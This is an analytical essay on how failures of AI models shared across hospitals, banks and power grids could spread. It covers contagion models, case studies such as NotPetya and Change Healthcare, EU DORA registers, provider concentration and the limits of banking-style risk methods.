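The simplest model treats each sector as a single block. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted it from Wassily Leontief's input-output model, which economists use to forecast how a change in one part of the economy affects the rest. Their inoperability input-output model has one equation:

q = Aq + c

A sector's inoperability is the share of its planned output that it fails to deliver, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (stopped). The list q gives the inoperability of every sector, and the list c gives the share of each sector's output that the original event stops directly. A is a table of dependences, whose entry aᵢⱼ is the inoperability that a complete stop in sector j would cause in sector i. A common shock therefore enters the model through c, and A describes contagion.

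The coefficients in this example are invented.

| Affected sector | If hospitals stop | If finance stops | If electricity stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Finance | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose a shared AI model fails and directly stops 10% of hospitals' work and 24% of finance's, but none of the electricity supply. Then

hospitals = 0.2 × finance + 0.5 × electricity + 0.10

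finance = 0.4 × electricity + 0.24

electricity = 0.1 × finance

Substituting the third line into the second gives finance = 0.24/0.96 = 0.25. Electricity is then 0.025 and hospitals 0.05 + 0.0125 + 0.10 = 0.1625. The model's failure directly caused losses totalling 34 percentage points, and the links between sectors added 9.75. If the only direct loss had been 24% in electricity, the links would have added 25.5 points.

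*On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model* (Oosterhaven, 2017) argues against using the inoperability input-output model to conclude, for example, that a government should protect electricity first. The model leaves out most of the positive indirect effects of a disaster and tends to overestimate the negative ones it includes. For example, if one bank's customers move to another, the second bank's gain offsets part of the loss.

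The model's coefficients are another difficulty. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015) point out in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input-Output Model* that the model is a straightforward application of ordinary input-output analysis, which works from what sectors buy from each other. Spending is a poor guide to dependence on AI, because a bank may spend a tiny part of its budget on an AI model that screens every payment.

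Fixed coefficients also fail when damage is severe. Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, in *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems*, give an example with two infrastructures. The first loses 60% of its output if the second stops, and the second loses 30% if the first stops. An event that directly stops 80% of the second leaves it 98% inoperable and the first 59%. By the same formula, an event that directly stopped 90% of the second would leave it 110% inoperable, which is impossible. Their model instead lets the coefficients change with the damage. For example, a telephone network can run on backup generators during a small power failure, but a complete blackout may stop it.

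A version with time in it adds a recovery rate, k, for each sector:

new q = old q + k × (Aq + c − old q)

For an infrastructure that typically takes 14 days to restore, k is 0.33, so with daily steps the gap between its current level and the level given by the basic equation shrinks by a third each day. But k applies to decline as well as recovery, so a sector that recovers fast must also fail fast. That doesn't suit a hospital whose staff can manage without an AI tool for a day, fall badly behind on the second, and return to normal an hour after the tool is restored.

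### Networks that need each other

Electricity and communication networks depend on each other. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) describes the Italian blackout of 2003 as a cascade between the two, in which power failures shut down communication switches, and some substations then lost their control signals and failed.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) turned this loop into a general model. The model has two networks with random links, and every node in one needs a particular partner in the other. Some nodes fail at random. Any node this cuts off from the main connected part of its own network stops working, and so does its partner. The partner's failure may cut off more nodes in the second network, whose partners then fail in the first, and so on.

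In a single network whose nodes have four links on average, the main connected part shrinks smoothly as nodes fail and disappears once three-quarters have failed. By Buldyrev and colleagues' formula, two such networks coupled together collapse when only about 39% of nodes have failed. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to almost none.

The assumption that every node needs a partner is extreme. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) relaxed it in *Interdependent networks* and found that collapse becomes gradual when the coupling is weaker. When every node in network B depends on network A, there is no sudden collapse if fewer than about 21% of A's nodes depend on B in return. Hospitals and AI providers are well below this threshold, because providers hardly depend on hospitals. Electricity is different because AI models run in data centres that need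 the grid. If grid operators came to need those models to keep the power on, the grid and the models would depend on each other.

Geography makes interdependent networks even more vulnerable. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) found that when nodes link only to their neighbours on a square lattice, any coupling between the networks makes the collapse sudden.

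All these models use the same crude rule for how failures spread, and changing it can reverse their conclusions. When a line fails in a real power grid, electricity takes other routes and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) simulated this on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, 5% of which failed at random. They added a communication network through which a control centre could detect overloads and cut supply or demand before the failures spread.

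In two versions of Korkali and colleagues' model, more coupling between the power grid and its communication network made the grid safer. Batteries kept the communication network running in one version, and parts of it could fail along with the local power supply in the other. More coupling made the grid more fragile only in a third version, where losing a communication node immediately shut down the power equipment connected to it. Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic because the industry's design standards aim to prevent such shutdowns.

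A model that helps operators relieve overloaded lines can make a grid safer, as long as the grid can keep running without it. However, the simulation assumed that the control centre always received correct measurements and chose the best response, so the result doesn't cover a model that sends wrong commands.

### Individual firms

Sector models ignore which firm within a sector has failed. To find out how much that matters, Diem, Borsos and colleagues used tax records to map the trade between 91,595 Hungarian companies, then simulated the failure of each one (*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, 2022). They found 32 companies that could each affect about 23% of the network's output, compared with 0.00017% for the median company.

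About two-thirds of the 32 companies depend on each other so heavily that if one stops, they all stop. The rest supply that core group with something it needs to keep running. Some are small and are on the list only because of who their customers are. The list also changes quickly, and 12 of the 32 companies on it in 2016 were no longer there in 2017.

Diem and colleagues then simulated the same 18% loss in electronic components in three ways: spread evenly over all 69 manufacturers, as the complete failure of one firm, and as a 59% loss at another. An inoperability model would give the same result for all three because it uses only the sector average, but in the simulations the damage reached very different parts of the economy.

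The study can't show whether AI providers would belong on such a list, because of how it treats services. It assumes that factories can't work without physical inputs, but that a missing service only reduces their output somewhat. It also assumes that no input is essential to hospitals, banks and other service organisations. Finally, it leaves out imports, so a Hungarian bank's American AI provider wouldn't appear.

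These assumptions strongly affect the results. When Diem and colleagues treated every input as essential, the top group grew to 66 companies that could each affect about 42% of output. The group disappeared when they treated no inputs as essential. Ignoring how easily customers could replace a supplier enlarged the original group from 32 companies to 743. To model AI failures, researchers would have to find out which organisations can work without their AI model and how soon they could switch to another.

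### NotPetya

Real attacks provide some evidence on both points. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made the data on infected computers unreadable. It entered Ukrainian companies through their tax software and reached multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, at a cost of $1.8 billion. It then compared those companies' customers with firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The customers' annual profits fell by an extra 1.3% of their assets, and their losses totalled about $7.3 billion, four times the direct damage.

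The researchers found no significant effect on the customers' own customers, or on the suppliers of the eight companies. Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected company's industry lost no profits. This is the best evidence that having alternative suppliers can stop a digital failure from spreading, although annual profits could hide a week of losses further down the supply chain.

Working by hand also helped. The shipping company Maersk took ten days to reinstall 45,000 computers, but its volume fell by only 20% because staff did the work manually. FedEx's European subsidiary was still using manual processes six weeks later.

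Some of the harm crossed sectors. NotPetya hit Nuance's cloud service, which hospitals used for dictation and transcription. The attack cost Nuance $92 million. The study covers mainly listed companies and leaves out the public sector, so it doesn't show what the attack cost the hospitals.

Affected customers drew on their bank credit lines, at higher interest rates, which helped them maintain investment and employment. If the cause had been a fault in an AI model that banks also used, it might have disrupted lending just when these customers needed it.

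### A day without outgoing payments

For finance, Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) used records of actual payments to simulate an attack in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*. The attack leaves one of the five most active US banks able to receive payments but not send them for a whole day. Money piles up at that bank while others run short. Another bank counts as impaired if its reserves at the end of the day are far enough below their usual level.

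On average, 6% of institutions became impaired, but they held 38% of the assets of all banks other than the one attacked. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the estimate at 31% of the network. If other banks responded by holding back their own payments, the number of impaired banks would barely increase, but the missing payments could exceed two and a half times the country's daily economic output.

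The scenario closest to the failure of a shared AI model comes from Eisenbach and colleagues, who used regulators' lists of service providers' clients and assumed that every client of one provider was hit at once. When the provider had several large and medium-sized clients, banks holding an average of 60% of assets became impaired. An AI model's failure would do this much damage only if it stopped its users from sending payments. A bank that loses its fraud filter can still send payments if it is willing to send them unchecked.

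If the attack continued, the average cash shortfall would reach $1 trillion on day five, up from $122 billion on day one, though most of this money would be delayed rather than lost. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) estimate that an attack during the market turmoil of February and March 2020 would have done about 50% more damage than one later that year.

### Change Healthcare

The clearest case of a failure passing from payments to hospitals began on 21 February 2024, when ransomware disabled much of Change Healthcare. The company carries insurance claims, approvals and payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies, and handles 15 billion transactions a year, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*.

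Between 9 and 12 March, the association surveyed hospitals about the effects, and *Change Healthcare cyberattack having significant disruptions on patient care, hospitals' finances* (2024) reports about 1,000 responses. Of these hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. More than 80% had cash-flow problems, and nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. At that rate, a hospital would have been at least $17 million short by the time it responded.

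Patients suffered because approvals stopped as well as payments. Chief Healthcare Executive (2024) reports that almost 40% of hospitals said delays were affecting care, and that 44% expected the financial effects to last two to four months.

Most hospitals had a fallback, but it rarely worked well. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *AHA* (2024) reports that, in the survey, 81% called their workarounds only somewhat successful, 11% said they hadn't worked, and two-thirds found it difficult or very difficult to switch clearing houses. The government made $2.5 billion of advance payments, according to SANS's *AHA Survey* (2024).

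The association represents hospitals, which were seeking help at the time, and the hospitals in most trouble may have been the most likely to respond. Even so, the Change Healthcare case shows that an organisation can harm patients even if it plays no part in treating them. An AI model that processed claims for many insurers could harm them in the same way.

### When the hospital next door has the same problem

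Disruption at one hospital can also affect others when patients go elsewhere. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of such attacks disrupted care, and that nearby emergency departments can become crowded as a result. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that when the WannaCry ransomware infected hospitals in England in 2017, total admissions at those hospitals fell by about 6% a day, but activity across all hospital trusts didn't change significantly.

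Uninfected hospitals may have taken the extra patients, or too few hospitals may have been infected to affect the total. If uninfected hospitals did absorb the load, a shared AI model would weaken that protection, because its failure would slow them down too.

### How long can each sector manage?

The evidence for hospitals and electricity grids is much thinner than for finance. The New York Fed's economists had records of real payments, while the figures for Change Healthcare come from a four-day survey and those for grids come from simulations. There is also little public evidence on how much grid operators rely on foundation models in late 2026, or whether any operators let a model control equipment without review.

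The harm from a failure depends partly on whether the AI advises a person, who decides what to do with its answer, or acts without review. In that second case, it can immediately block a payment or send a caller to the wrong place, and people find out later, if at all.

The times below are rough estimates for an outage, based on the cases above and the nature of each job. Nobody has measured them directly. The last row describes a use that is possible but not established.

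| Sector and use | Does a person review it first? | What can take over | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals: drafting notes, sorting messages | Usually | Staff do it themselves | A day or more, as work piles up |
| Hospitals: answering a nurse line, monitoring patients at home | Often not | Nurses, if enough are on duty | Minutes to hours |
| Hospitals and insurers: claims and approvals | Sometimes | Telephone, paper, another clearing house | Days for approvals, weeks for cash |
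| Finance: research and reports | Usually | Staff | Days |
| Finance: screening payments for fraud | Often not | Older filters, manual checks on the largest payments | Hours |
| Electricity: forecasting demand, planning repairs | Usually | Older forecasting software, experienced operators | Hours to a day |
| Electricity: controlling equipment | No | Automatic safety switches, manual control | Seconds to minutes |

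The effects of a failure vary as much within each sector as between sectors, so a single coefficient for "hospitals" would average a late clinic letter with an unanswered call about chest pain. Fallbacks also become harder to sustain the longer a failure lasts. Nurses can cover a telephone line for an evening, but after three days they will have neglected other work.

These times are no guide to how quickly a silent failure does harm. A fraud filter that works without review can do harm with its first wrong decision. When a model only advises, a doctor or an engineer has a chance to catch the mistake, but only by checking the answer before acting on it. Such checking is hardest to keep up when the model has been right for months.

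## What data would a credible estimate need?

Nobody has measured how long most organisations could manage without their AI models, and several other numbers in the calculations so far were invented. Replacing these with measured values would take eight kinds of data. Financial supervisors in the European Union already collect some of this data, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to file a register of their technology contracts. No comparable register appears to exist for hospitals or electricity companies.

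| What an estimate needs | Who holds it now | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, model and version behind each use | Providers, suppliers, some user organisations | Surveys of which providers firms use | The model and version at each organisation |
| Suppliers and clouds in between | Suppliers; EU supervisors, for finance | Family trees of downloadable models, some announcements | The base model behind most commercial products |
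| Function, and whether a person reviews the output | User organisations | Surveys by type of use | The harm per hour if it stops |
| Fallback and recovery time | User organisations; EU supervisors, for finance | Almost nothing | Times from real tests |
| Links between user organisations | Payment systems, tax offices, claims processors | Totals for whole sectors | Links that cross sectors |
| Correlation between models' errors | Researchers and providers | Results on exam-style tests | Results on real work |
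| Spare capacity at each provider | Providers | Very little | Where customers would go if a rival failed |
| Incidents and their costs | Supervisors, providers, insurers | Status pages, yearly totals, collections of news reports | Which organisations each failure reached, and most silent failures |

### The EU register

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the forms on which a firm lists each contract, the function it supports and the chain of companies behind it, with a rank for each company. If a bank buys a fraud filter from a software supplier, the supplier has rank 1. The company whose AI model the filter uses might have rank 2, and the cloud service that runs the model rank 3. Every company needs a standard identification number, so a supervisor can find the same provider in thousands of registers even if firms spell its name differently.

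For services that support a critical or important function, the firm also grades how hard the supplier would be to replace, on a four-step scale from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable". It states whether it has an exit plan, how serious the impact would be if the service stopped, and whether it has identified another supplier. It also gives a target recovery time for each function, though the actual recovery time in an outage may be very different.

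Coarse grades like these may be enough to rank providers. In the small network used earlier to compare centrality measures, provider P2 ranked first as long as the clearing house's dependence on it was above 0.28. If "highly complex" to replace meant a dependence between 0.5 and 0.9, that grade alone would be enough to rank P2 first, but the range is far too wide for estimating a loss in euros.

The register has several gaps in its coverage of AI. It identifies companies but not models, and none of its 19 types of service is AI. A bank might file a language model under "software-as-a-service" along with its payroll system. A bank that downloads a free model and runs its own copy may have no contract to list. Firms must record subcontractors only if they underpin a critical or important function, so a supervisor can't see the model provider behind a tool the bank considers minor.

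Naming the alternative supplier is optional, but estimating overload requires knowing where customers would go. With those names, a supervisor could check whether most of one provider's customers planned to switch to the same rival and, if so, compare their combined demand with the rival's spare capacity before a failure.

### How concentrated is the use of models?

The best recent figures come from a survey of financial firms, technology vendors and regulators in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. The top three cloud companies served more than 80% of the firms. Among the regulators, 48% also used OpenAI, so some could lose their own AI tools in the same outage as the firms they supervise.

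The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives the top three model providers the 44% share mentioned earlier, which looks much lower. The equivalent figures are 73% for cloud providers and 33% for data providers. But these are shares of all the mentions of providers, not of firms. If 100 firms all used OpenAI and each also used two small providers that no other firm used, OpenAI would have only a third of the mentions, although its failure would affect every firm. The survey also covered every kind of AI, and foundation models made up 17% of the uses.

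Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security* reports that the British survey covered 118 firms. The survey appears every two years, and Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) said the next edition was due in 2026. That is a long gap for a credible estimate, because the share of uses that came from third parties rose from 17% to a third between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, and a model can now come out, disappear and return within a month, as Fable 5 did.

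Official US figures on hospital AI mostly cover predictive tools, which estimate things like a patient's chance of returning to hospital. Many of these tools don't use a foundation model. The federal health-technology office reported in 2025 that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient-record software in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Most of these hospitals got the tools from the company that made their record software, so record-software companies would probably be the quickest place to ask about foundation models too.

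Like the simplest centrality measure, these surveys count users without weighing how much each one depends on the model.

### Two products, one base model

Blier-Wong (2026) points out in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* that different commercial services can depend on the same underlying model, training data or cloud provider. If an insurer buys a fallback from a second vendor, it may therefore have the same defect as the original service.

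Suppose ten suppliers each sell a triage tool to a tenth of a country's hospitals, and seven of the tools use base model X while three use base model Y. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the shares. One divided by that sum is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated. This number is 1/(10 × 0.1²) = 10 when the shares are counted by supplier, but 1/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 1.7, when they are counted by base model.

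A company that sells an AI tool may treat the base model as a trade secret, and may switch to a cheaper one without telling its customers. Downloadable models are easier to trace. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a model's page can list the model it came from and whether it is a fine-tune, a compressed copy or a merger of several models. Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg used such records in 2025 to study family trees among 1.86 million models. These trees can show which fine-tunes might share a flaw, but not whether a hospital uses any of them. They also depend on developers declaring the parent model correctly.

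Stanford University's Ecosystem Graphs project links datasets, models and finished products, including closed ones. In March 2023 it covered 262 of these, from 63 organisations. Researchers compiled it largely from public information, so a product is hard to include if its maker doesn't disclose the base model.

Even the right model name and version may not be enough. Blier-Wong notes that a provider can change settings, such as how much computation a model uses for reasoning, without changing the version that customers see. An organisation's old test results may then overstate how well the current service works. The organisation could catch some of these changes by running the same few hundred test cases every week and keeping the answers.

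*The AI resilience challenge*, a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, extends the problem to products with no common supplier. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), the report distinguishes concentration, where organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic. It sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread, and advises organisations to map their dependence beyond their direct suppliers. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that failures could spread across entire industries.

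The report offers a way to classify risks but no evidence of their size. The researchers interviewed 50 people, 36 of them Zurich executives, and Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study didn't measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. Mapping suppliers would show only how concentrated they are. Measuring how correlated the systems' failures are requires testing them on the same cases, and the tests so far have mostly used exam questions.

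Blier-Wong proposes a suitable experiment for insurance, but nobody has run it yet. Researchers would run several insurers' loss models on the same storms and buildings, once with a shared base model and once with separately trained ones, and compare how often their errors coincide. They would then repeat this after each insurer had fine-tuned the shared model on its own claims. The second comparison would measure the share of a base model's faults that remain after fine-tuning, a number the centrality calculation lacked.

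### Filling in the missing links

Bank researchers have long faced a similar lack of data. They often know how much each bank has lent and borrowed in total, but not who lent to whom. The traditional solution, called maximum entropy, spreads the lending as evenly as the totals allow:

loan from i to j = (total lent by i × total borrowed by j) / (all lending)

with a correction because banks don't lend to themselves. Minimum density does the opposite and looks for the smallest number of loans that fits the totals, on the reasoning that each business relationship costs money to keep up.

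Suppose banks A and B have each lent 50, and banks C and D have each borrowed 50. C then defaults and repays nothing.

| | Maximum entropy | Minimum density |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loans | Four loans of 25 | Two loans of 50 |
| Loss from C's default | A and B lose 25 each | One of them loses 50 |
| Failures if A and B have equity of 30 each | None | One |
| Failures if A and B have equity of 20 each | Two | One |

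Both maps fit the known totals, but they produce different predictions about whether anyone fails. Maximum entropy gives the milder result when equity is 30 and the worse one when equity is 20.

The errors in real networks can be large. For the 1,802 German banks mentioned earlier, maximum entropy would put a loan on nearly all of the 3.2 million possible links, but most of the banks were attached to a small core. Kartik Anand, Ben Craig and Goetz von Peter (2015) found in German data that maximum entropy understated contagion and minimum density overstated it, so together they gave a useful range. The example with equity of 20 suggests that the true level of contagion can fall outside that range. Paolo Mistrulli (2011) found that maximum entropy usually understated contagion among Italian banks but could overstate it, depending on the banks' capital and on how much lenders recovered from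 failed borrowers.

In the broadest comparison, *The Missing Links* (2018), Kartik Anand and colleagues tested reconstruction methods on 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions where the real links were known. No method was best at both identifying which banks had dealt with each other and estimating the amounts.

These methods would work less well for AI because they need totals. A bank's accounts report its total loans to other banks, but a hospital publishes no total for its dependence on AI. Dependences also don't add up the way loans do. If a task needs one model to transcribe a conversation and another to summarise it, the hospital's dependence on each can be 0.9, which gives a sum of 1.8.

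The Cambridge survey shows how little the available totals reveal. If OpenAI failed, the firms in most trouble would be those with no other provider. From the totals of 76% for OpenAI, 57% for Google and 35% for Anthropic, the share of firms that use OpenAI but neither of the other two could be anything from 0 to 43%. Maximum entropy amounts here to assuming that firms choose each provider independently, which gives

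0.76 × (1 − 0.57) × (1 − 0.35) = 0.21

or 21%. Nothing in the totals makes that more likely to be true than 5% or 40%.

Researchers can estimate this share by asking firms to list all their providers. Answers from 400 firms chosen at random would make the estimate accurate to within about four percentage points. The Cambridge researchers could probably calculate the share already for the firms that answered, since many of those firms must have named more than one provider.

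A random sample gives good estimates of averages but will probably miss an organisation that everybody relies on. A sample of 400 firms out of 20,000 would have a 2% chance of including a particular clearing house. A supervisor would do better to map every clearing house, payment system and large hospital group, and sample only the rest.

### Records of past failures

DORA also requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 of them in 2025, of which 29% (about 980) came from a failure at a third party. Each affected firm files its own report, so one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports. The authorities left out roughly 15% of the incidents because they hadn't received a final report in time.

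The cost figures are close to useless so far. Almost 40% of the reports gave the cost as zero, about 10% gave less than €1,000, and another 15% left the field blank. The authorities suspect that firms left out staff time, which they were supposed to include. Some firms also entered a date in the field for money recovered.

The reports are more informative about contagion. Fewer than 18% of the incidents affected another financial firm that dealt with the one reporting. For the branching ratio to reach one, each of those incidents would have needed to cause new failures at five or six other firms on average, which seems unlikely for ordinary incidents. This is only mildly reassuring, because the system could still be "robust yet fragile", as lending networks can. The forms have a field for the number of such firms each incident affected, so the authorities could calculate an average instead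 of a percentage.

Combining the reports with the register, as the authorities plan to do, would be even more useful. Suppose 200 firms list an AI provider as supporting a critical function. On an ordinary day two of them report a major incident, and on the day of an outage 30 do. The outage then caused about 28 extra incidents, a rate of 14%. Repeating this calculation over several outages would test centrality rankings against real losses, which no one has yet done. Extra reports from firms that dealt with the provider's customers but not with the provider itself would be a sign of contagion.

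The method would miss anything below the reporting threshold or outside finance, which can be a lot. During the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, generators kept the major banks' and insurers' data centres running, but many customers had no internet connection and card terminals stopped working. A perfect register of the banks' own suppliers wouldn't have shown this risk, because it came from the customers' telephone network.

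The most detailed public records on AI providers are their status pages, which give the start and end of each declared incident but not the customers it affected. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports. They are useful for learning what can go wrong, but the number of entries partly reflects what interests journalists. Neither source is likely to contain many silent failures.

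Insurance claims might reveal some shared failures. Cueto reports Zurich's view that shared weaknesses could show up as patterns in claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits at otherwise separate organisations. An insurer that covered 50 hospitals might see that ten of them had missed the same kind of fracture, even if each hospital knew only of its own case. The insurer could link the cases to a shared model only if it had recorded which model each hospital used. Data on AI losses are still very limited, according to the research arm of the reinsurer Swiss Re, as reported by Reinsurance News.

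### Why the worst cases stay uncertain

Better records would help least with the rarest events. Suppose no leading provider has had an outage of several days in three years. The yearly probability of such an outage could still be as high as 63%, because at that probability three years in a row without one would happen 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). It would take 298 years without such an outage to show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below 1%.

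This uncertainty makes the estimate of risk uncertain too. In the earlier example of a shared model, after three years without a failure, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases could still be anywhere between 1 and 101.

Pooling the records of five providers gives 15 years of experience and lowers the upper limit from 63% to 18%. But this assumes that the providers are equally reliable and fail independently, and the purpose of the estimate is to find out whether they do.

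Analysts could also extrapolate from short outages, which are common. They might assume that, among outages longer than an hour, the share lasting more than *x* hours is *x*⁻ᵃ. With 100 such outages and a best estimate of 1.5 for *a*, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 1.2 to 1.8. One in 170 of these outages would last more than three days if *a* is 1.2, but only one in 2,200 if it is 1.8. The formula may also be wrong, since long outages can have different causes from short ones. For example, a government order made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, which nobody could have predicted by studying server faults.

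Insurers have the same difficulty with large claims. Blier-Wong warns that extracting more information from existing claims "does not supply another observed large loss", and that simulations add information only under their own assumptions.

For cloud failures, insurers partly avoid the problem by starting from an assumed event and leaving its probability aside. They call this an accumulation scenario because many claims could accumulate from one cause. The insurer chooses a provider and a length of outage, finds the customers who depend on that provider, estimates what each would lose, and applies the terms of their policies. *Cloud Down* (2018), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide, did this for a hypothetical outage that took a leading cloud provider offline in the United States for three to six days. It estimated business losses of up to about $15 billion,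 with insurers paying up to about $3 billion.

The same method would work for an AI provider, but hidden dependence would distort the estimate. Suppose an insurer has 400 customers who list the provider as a supplier, and 150 more who use it through other software without knowing it. Each customer loses €10,000 for every hour of an outage, and their policies pay for losses after the first eight hours.

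| Length of outage | Customers' total loss | Insurer's estimate, from 400 customers | What the insurer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | €33 million | €0 | €0 |
| 24 hours | €132 million | €64 million | €88 million |
| 72 hours | €396 million | €256 million | €352 million |

Including the missing 150 customers raises the insurer's bill by more than a third. The six-hour outage costs customers €33 million but the insurer pays nothing, so a researcher who relied on paid claims would miss the most common outages.

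An insurer can also compare scenarios without knowing their probabilities. If a second provider had half as many customers but took twice as long to recover, the insurer could work out which provider's failure would cost it more and check that it had enough capital for either. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an outage would still need to know how likely the outage was.

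## Where does the comparison with banks break down?

Better data would improve these estimates, but some errors would remain, because economists designed the methods for banks that owe each other money. Organisations that share an AI model differ from such banks in six main ways.

| Difference | Effect on an estimate made with banking methods | Can the method be repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has no fixed total and no single unit | Usually too low if contract values stand in for harm | Mostly, by estimating each kind of harm separately |
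| Each safeguard stops only some harms | Too low | Mostly, with a separate buffer for each kind of harm |
| Some users can switch model in minutes, others can't for months | Too high for most users, too low for a few | Yes, with measured switching times |
| A provider can repair every copy it runs at once | Too high | Yes |
| A failure can stay hidden for weeks | Too low | Only in part, because nobody knows how long detection takes |
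| Models change faster than data accumulate | Wrong in either direction, and too confident | Only in part |

### No fixed total and no common unit

A loan is for a stated amount, so a lender can't lose more than it is owed, and in the clearing example the losses added up to the sum that Bank A failed to pay. The price of an AI contract is a poor guide to the harm a failure would cause, as spending was in the inoperability model. A hospital might pay €20,000 a year for a triage tool whose failure could lead to deaths, while an advertising agency pays €200,000 for a tool whose failure would disrupt its work for an afternoon. An analyst who treated these contracts like loans would rank the agency's failure as more serious. Price can also overstate the harm, because staff can often catch up on postponed work the next day.

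Harm from AI is also measured in several units. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible rate for converting exposed customer records into dollars, and that fixing one merely hides a value judgement. But governments do set such rates, as when transport departments put a money value on a prevented death to decide which roads to improve.

A regulator may not need an exact dollar value for a delayed operation to rank providers. Suppose provider X's failure would cost $10 million and delay 100 operations, while provider Y's would cost $2 million and delay 1,000. Y is more dangerous if each delay is valued at more than about $8,900 ($8 million divided by 900). People who value a delay at $20,000 and people who value it at $200,000 would therefore agree on the ranking.

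### Does capital have a counterpart?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing around an AI system works like a bank's equity. A bank with equity of 10 can absorb a loss of 10 from a bad loan, a fraud or a fall in share prices, because equity and losses are both money. A later payment can also make up for a loss of money. The safeguards around an AI agent include human review, limits on what the agent can reach, and ways to undo its actions. An organisation can't substitute one for another, since extra reviewers won't restore deleted data.

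Safeguards also weaken when organisations need them most. In one simulation, an attack makes harmful actions more likely and more far-reaching, and cuts the chance of correcting them from 85% to 25%. The average loss is $1,775 per session, more than twice the $838 an analyst would get by multiplying separate averages for likelihood, severity and reach.

Their theorem on irreversible harm by a single agent goes further. Suppose that an irreversible failure has probability p and costs at least L. If nothing prevents it, the average loss in the worst 1 − t of cases is at least

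L × min(1, p/(1 − t))

however much the organisation spends on review and on ways to undo actions. In their example, L is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and t is 0.99, which gives almost $30,000. The simulated loss is about $148,000, because many failures cost far more than the minimum. The organisation's limit is $2,500.

Like their theorem for large fleets, this one assumes that review comes too late to stop an irreversible action. If a person has to approve each payment before it leaves, the result depends on how many bad payments the approver catches. Leaving aside recoverable losses, the approver would have to catch more than 98% of them to reduce the loss from $148,000 to below $2,500. Two independent checks that each catch 90% would together let through only 1%, leaving a loss of about $1,500. If both checkers were AI models with an error correlation of 0.42, the average between leading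 models in one of the earlier studies, they would let through 4.8%, leaving a loss of about $7,100.

The example itself also has a weakness, because the irreversible harm in it is a payment that nobody can recall. A bank can't undo such a payment, but it can reimburse the customer out of its capital, just as capital covers a defaulted loan without making the borrower repay. The test should be whether money can compensate for the harm, not whether anyone can reverse the action. By that test, capital doesn't work against a patient's death, but it does work against many AI failures at banks, and the Basel rules already require banks to hold some against losses from failed systems.

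So the argument largely holds for hospitals. A model that gives each hospital a single buffer will understate the risk, because a hospital may have plenty of paper forms for an outage but no way to catch wrong advice. The analyst can instead give each hospital two buffers, one for outages and one for wrong advice.

### How quickly users can switch

A user organisation can sometimes replace a failed model within minutes, as most users of Fable 5 did in June 2026, whereas a bank can't exchange a failed borrower for a sound one after the loan has gone bad. Retired models are a harder test of users' ability to switch, because they don't come back.

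Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median delay was 39 days. Longer notice helped, with 13% of projects late when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its interfaces, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. Projects whose code could already send requests to several models were about as late as the rest.

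These figures overstate the disruption, because some of the projects were probably not in active use. Two people checked a sample by hand and found that only 40% of the late changes repaired a product that had stopped working. Open-source projects are also a poor guide to hospitals, which presumably employ someone to read the notices.

The effort varied widely. Software that only sent prompts to a model typically needed six new lines of code, while software built on a fine-tuned model needed nearly 700. Testing can take longer than rewriting. The software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first change of model and a couple of weeks once it had a routine, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025).

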